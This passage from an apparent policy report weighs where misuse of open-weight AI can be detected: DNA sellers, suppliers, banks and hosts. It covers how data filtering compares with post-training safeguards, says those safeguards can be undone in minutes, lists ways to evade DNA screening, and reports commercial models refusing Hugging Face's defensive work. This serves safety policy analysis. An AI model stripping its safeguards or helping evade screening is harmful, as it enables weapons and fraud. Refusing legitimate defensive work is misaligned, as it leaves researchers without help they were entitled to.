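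In biology, a seller of synthetic DNA may be the last outsider who can intervene. It can compare an order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check that the buyer works at a real laboratory. Software does most of the comparison, but experts have to look at doubtful matches, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. A buyer could avoid these checks by splitting an order among several sellers, choosing one that doesn't screen, or making the DNA on its own machine. Sellers would catch more split orders if they shared order information with each other, but customers consider their designs trade secrets.

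Screening is also weaker against qualified scientists. The chikungunya researchers who used Claude might have passed an identity check, and a laboratory that already has samples of a virus may need to order very little. In such cases, a seller can't replace an AI provider that reads the plan.

Suppliers can also notice some weapons projects. The procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find parts still had to ask companies for prices. A supplier can check the buyer against sanctions lists, but it may see only a middleman in a third country.

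### Safeguards built in before release

Developers can also make an open-weight model less useful to wrongdoers before publishing it, for example by making it unable to explain how to alter a virus. This can prevent misuse, but it doesn't alert anyone when a user asks for such help.

The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found that this can resist harmful retraining more than ten times as well as defences added after training, with little loss of general ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

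Filtering has worked best when developers removed whole areas of science, and in several studies it reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. But it was ineffective in one test for gpt-oss. Filtering also does little to stop a model from producing abuse or complying with harmful requests, which require little special knowledge. Its value for cybersecurity is unclear, because the same skills are used for attack and defence. A capable operator might also put the missing material into the prompt.

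Defences added after training are much weaker. The UK AI Security Institute says people can undo current ones in minutes with a few dozen training examples. It recommends that outside testers get full access before release and try to retrain the model for harmful uses, so that the developer learns what a determined user could do with it.

A developer can also release a model over an API first, where it can watch for misuse, and publish the weights later. People planning misuse can wait for the weights, though, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not do the same with existing copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

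### The case against wider monitoring

Privacy is the most general objection. Prompts can reveal an illness, a legal dispute or a political opinion, and records that a company keeps for one purpose can be used for another. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They propose that cloud companies use only information they already hold and report a customer only on reasonable suspicion. This proposal suits large training runs but is less helpful for detecting misuse, because the least intrusive information, such as hours of use, also reveals the least about fraud or hacking. Automated checks that store nothing are a better compromise for hosts, although they miss misuse that is spread out over time.

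Security researchers fear that monitoring will flag them as criminals because they write attack code, ask about weaknesses and remove models' safeguards. Commercial models have already refused to help Hugging Face with defensive work. Vetted access and quick appeals can reduce this problem. Researchers can also run open-weight models themselves, which is a strong reason not to ban private use.

Rules can harm competition too. If every host had to employ a misuse team costing $600,000 a year, the host in the earlier example, with a trillion tokens a day, would spend about 4% of its revenue on the team. A host a tenth of its size would spend 38%. Exempting small hosts would solve that problem, but wrongdoers would then know which hosts to use. A better solution would be for several small hosts to share classifiers and a misuse team, provided that competitors could lawfully share information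 about suspects.

Another objection is that only added risk should count, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older software. If scam letters written from a template find 10 victims and letters written by AI find 12, the model adds two. Monitoring every user of the model could prevent at most those two, while a bank's checks could help all 12. This is a strong argument for funding banks' checks before hosts' checks to fight fraud.

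The argument is weaker for other harms. A model adds a lot of risk if it lets a novice carry out a break-in that once took an expert. If each new model adds 7% to a danger and people compare it only with the one before, every release looks acceptable, yet ten releases almost double the danger. Comparing every model with the same starting date would avoid this. Added risk is also hard to measure without some record of how criminals use models, so with no monitoring at all, both sides would be guessing.

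Strict rules in one country may eventually push customers to go abroad or use their own machines, so Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential. But even a worldwide agreement among cloud companies would make little difference to wrongdoers who need only one graphics card, which is a reason to spend on detectors that work wherever the model runs.

### The best-placed detector for each kind of misuse

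The choices in this table are judgements, and they assume that the wrongdoer runs the model privately.

| Misuse | Best-placed detector | What it can notice | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The bank receiving the money | Many strangers paying one new account | Cryptocurrency and networks of accounts |
| Break-ins and data theft | The attacked company | Odd log-ins, bulk exports, use of planted passwords | Very fast attacks, quiet spies and small victims |
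| Misuse by employees or AI agents | The employer | Requests and actions that don't fit the job | Employers that don't look or don't report |
| Hijacking of a self-hosted model | The model's operator | Unknown users and unexplained load | Servers that nobody looks after |
| Influence campaigns | Social media companies | Accounts that share devices and post together | Private groups and separate websites |
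| Sexual images of children | Platforms and hotlines for shared images; police for private collections | Known images, suspicious new ones, forum activity | Images that never leave a private computer |
| Biological weapons | Sellers of synthetic DNA | Dangerous sequences and unsuitable buyers | Qualified scientists, existing samples and sellers that don't screen |
| Conventional weapons | Suppliers of parts and export-control agencies | Orders for sensitive parts | Middlemen and design work that needs no parts |
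| Mass surveillance by a state | Telephone companies, journalists and whistleblowers | Demands for bulk data and new equipment | Companies and staff that the state controls |
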